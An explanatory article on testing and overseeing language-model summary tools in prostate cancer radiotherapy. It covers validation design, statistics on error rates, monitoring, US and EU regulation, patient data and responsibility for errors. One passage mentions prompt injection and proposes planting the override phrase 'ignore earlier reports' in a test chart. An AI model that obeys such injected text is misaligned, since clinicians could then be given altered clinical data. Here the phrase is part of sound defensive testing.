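
### The time that checking takes

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians without the source document caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions. *One note in three* (2026) cites a company's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of the reviewer's findings may have been false alarms, but a clinician's approval is weak evidence that a note is correct.

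Proper checking can use up the time a tool saves. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 17 eye doctors in Kyoto either edited AI drafts or wrote from scratch. Editing a discharge summary took an average of 59 seconds less than writing one, with a confidence interval from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost. Referral letters took longer with the drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a study of 146,000 patient conversations.

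Most respondents to the Mayo Clinic's survey saved less than five minutes a day with its visit summaries. If checking the risk inputs took three minutes per man, two new patients a day would cancel that saving. Links to the source documents should make checking faster. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a pilot on heart failure, physicians with linked summaries often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy. A clinic can also reserve the full check for outputs that will influence treatment.

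### Before a clinic uses a tool

The clinic should first write down the task in a sentence or two, such as "For men with newly diagnosed, untreated prostate cancer, list every PSA, Gleason score, clinical T stage and core count, with its date and source. Do not recommend treatment." Using the model for men who have already had surgery would then require testing it separately on their records.

The next step is to run the tool on consecutive charts from the clinic's own records, excluding any used to write the prompt. Two people should independently extract the correct answers from those charts without seeing the tool's output, and a third should settle disagreements.

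Hard cases belong in a separate set with its own results, because mixing them in would distort the overall error rate. This set should include:

- a grade that a second pathologist changed
- a recent PSA taken after ADT began
- growth outside the prostate on MRI with a normal rectal examination
- targeted cores in a man near the 50% limit
- a PSA of exactly 20
- a missing rectal examination
- a scanned report from another hospital

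Ding and colleagues also warn of prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions that the model then follows. One test document should therefore contain a sentence such as "ignore earlier reports".

The clinic then needs an error limit for each field, based on what a mistake would do to treatment. These limits are only examples:

| Field | Error that could change treatment | Highest acceptable rate |
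|---|---|---|
| Gleason score | 4 + 3 instead of 3 + 4, or an outdated grade | 1% |
| Clinical T stage | MRI finding entered as T3 | 1% |
| PSA before treatment | Value taken after ADT began | 1% |
| Cancer in nodes or bones | Missed metastasis | 1% |
| Positive cores | Count on the wrong side of 50% | 2% |
| Size of MRI lesion | Rarely any | 5% |

Finally, the tool should run for several weeks on each day's patients without showing its output to the treating doctors. Staff compare the output with what the doctors recorded. This silent run can reveal problems that tests on old charts miss, such as an outside pathology report that arrives after the tool has written its summary.

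### How many charts to test

A test with no serious errors doesn't mean the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* charts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 charts this gives 2.95%, and for 300 charts 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of charts gives nearly the same answer.

| Charts with no serious error | Upper 95% limit | Errors per 500 men at that limit |
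|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 48 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 15 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 or 2 |

Checking 100 charts without finding a serious error therefore can't establish that a tool meets a 1% limit. One serious error in 300 charts raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and the clinic would need to check about 475 charts, with no further serious errors, to bring it below 1%. The sample also needs enough hard cases. If only 20 charts contain conflicting pathology reports and the tool handles them all correctly, its error rate on such charts could still be as high as 14%.

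The calculation assumes that future charts will resemble the tested ones. If the clinic starts taking referrals from a hospital with a different report layout, the old result may not apply.

### Checks at each use

Before a summary influences treatment, someone should go through the originals:

1. Find every pathology report, including reviews from other hospitals, and read the grade and core counts.
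2. Find the last reliable PSA before the biopsy and before any ADT, and check whether the man takes finasteride or dutasteride.
3. Find the rectal examination in the consultation notes and take the clinical T stage from there.
4. Enter these values into the rule-based code and compare its risk group with the one in the summary.
5. Confirm that the guideline's name, year and version match the ones the clinic currently uses.

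The values in step 4 must come from the originals. If the person checking the 70-year-old's chart copied 4 + 3 from the summary, the code would return unfavourable intermediate risk and appear to confirm the mistake.

Reading the originals before the summary may also reduce the influence of a wrong summary. It won't always prevent errors, since all the doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues committed to an answer first and some still abandoned a correct one.

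### After the launch

The clinic should log each correction with the tool's value, the correct value, the source and whether the error would have changed treatment. A falling number of corrections could mean fewer errors or less careful checking, so the clinic also needs someone to read a random sample of charts without seeing the tool's output.

Small samples can take months to reveal a rise in errors. If the rate of serious errors doubles from 1% to 2% of charts, the chance of finding at least one in a monthly sample of 50 charts rises from 40% to 64%. Staff should combine several months' results and investigate every serious error individually.

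The clinic should rerun its test set after any change to the model, the prompt, the record system or the guideline. Updates can make a tool worse, as the decline in Copilot's citations showed. Because the clinic can't retest after an update it doesn't know about, its contract should require the vendor to announce model changes in advance.

Errors that reach a patient, and near misses, belong in the same incident reporting system as other radiotherapy errors. In the US, ASTRO and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine sponsor a national system, RO-ILS. Language models may help analyze incidents. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro's root-cause analyses matched those of experts more than 90% of the time.

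### US device rules

The FDA regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that software must meet to fall outside the definition:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as reports and guidelines.
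- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- The professional can review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

Applied to prostate radiotherapy, these conditions suggest the following:

| Tool | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record summary for an oncologist | Not a device | The FDA lists patient summaries as an example |
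| List of guideline options for a man's risk group | Not a device if the oncologist can review the basis | It matches patient facts to a guideline |
| PSA doubling-time calculator | Unclear | Repeated tests may count as a pattern |
| Software that interprets MRI or PSMA PET images | Device | It analyses images |
| Software that creates a radiotherapy plan from scans | Device | The FDA gives this example |
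| Treatment advice for patients | Device | The exclusion covers only tools for professionals |

The doubling-time calculator is a borderline case for being a device under the guidance. Single laboratory results count as medical information, and separate measurements taken at visits generally don't form a pattern. But the FDA classes software that analyses a day's series of troponin blood tests as a device because it "analyzes a pattern". PSA tests months apart look more like separate results, but a vendor should ask the FDA.

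The FDA recommends that software meet the fourth condition by identifying its inputs, describing how its developers validated it, and flagging missing data. These recommendations would improve any summary tool. The agency also does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A man with favourable intermediate-risk cancer has several options, so a tool that offered him only radiotherapy would not qualify.

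The guidance's examples do not include a general chatbot. A chatbot's status depends mainly on what its maker intends it for, so a general writing assistant is not a device merely because a doctor asks it about ADT. A company that sells the same model for treatment advice has to meet the four conditions or follow the device rules. Software outside the device definition has not passed an FDA test of accuracy, so the clinic may be the only one to test it.

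### EU device and AI rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, in force for new devices since May 2021, covers software whose maker intends it for a medical purpose. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent body must assess it before sale. The regulation has no exemption like the American one for software whose reasoning a doctor can review, so a tool that lists treatments for a man's risk group could count as a medical device in the EU but not in the US.

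The AI Act adds a second set of rules for high-risk AI, which includes AI that is a medical device needing independent assessment, or a safety component of one. Developers must manage risks, control data quality, keep records and design for human oversight. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. Under the Act's original text, these duties start for medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028, so hospitals should check the date in the latest amended text.

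A general chatbot is not a medical device in the EU if its developer gives it no medical purpose. Since August 2025, the developer has had duties under the AI Act, such as technical documentation, but these don't include clinical testing. A hospital that builds a treatment tool on the chatbot can become the manufacturer itself. The device regulation has a limited exemption for tools that a hospital makes and uses in-house, if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

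### Professional guidance

The European Society for Medical Oncology's 2025 guidance is the most specific to language models. It separates tools for patients, tools for clinicians and background systems that extract data or write summaries. Tools for clinicians need formal validation, and a human remains accountable for the decision. Background systems need testing before use, continuous monitoring and retesting when processes or data sources change. Including visit summaries is useful because they could easily escape scrutiny as paperwork.

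ESTRO and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine published a joint guideline in 2024 on developing, validating and reporting AI models in radiotherapy. The American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2024 principles are broader and include transparency, accountability, fairness and privacy. Neither document gives an error limit for a Gleason score, so each clinic has to set its own.

### Patient data

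Testing a public chatbot usually means removing identifying details first. Ehsan and colleagues changed ages, tumour origins, laboratory details and dates to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. That works for a test but not for patient care. For example, one standard HIPAA method keeps only the year of each date, so PSA tests from January and October 2025 would both be dated "2025", and nobody could calculate a doubling time.

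Using a model in patient care requires identifiable records and a legal basis for sharing them. In the US, a company that processes these records for a hospital must sign a business associate agreement, which limits what it can do with them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data extra protection and requires a written contract with any outside processor. A doctor who pastes a chart into a personal chatbot account usually has neither contract.

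Running a model on the hospital's own computers reduces the exposure of patient data, but cloud models may be more capable. Ding and colleagues recommend that either kind retrieve only the records it needs and keep an audit log. For safety, staff can also use the log to check whether the model received the specialist's review.

### Who answers for an error

The oncologist who prescribes 18 months of ADT is responsible for that prescription, even if the summary contained errors. But making the oncologist the only safeguard would be unfair and ineffective, because so many doctors miss errors in fluent drafts. The hospital is responsible for choosing and testing the tool and for giving staff enough time to check its output. The vendor is responsible for the product and for announcing changes to it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after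 9 December 2026, makes the vendor's responsibility more explicit by treating software as a product.

Within the clinic, each task needs a named person. A radiation oncologist can set the error limits, a physicist or data specialist can run the tests, and someone has to update the risk rules when a guideline changes. One of them also needs the authority to switch the tool off immediately if wrong grades start appearing in its summaries.
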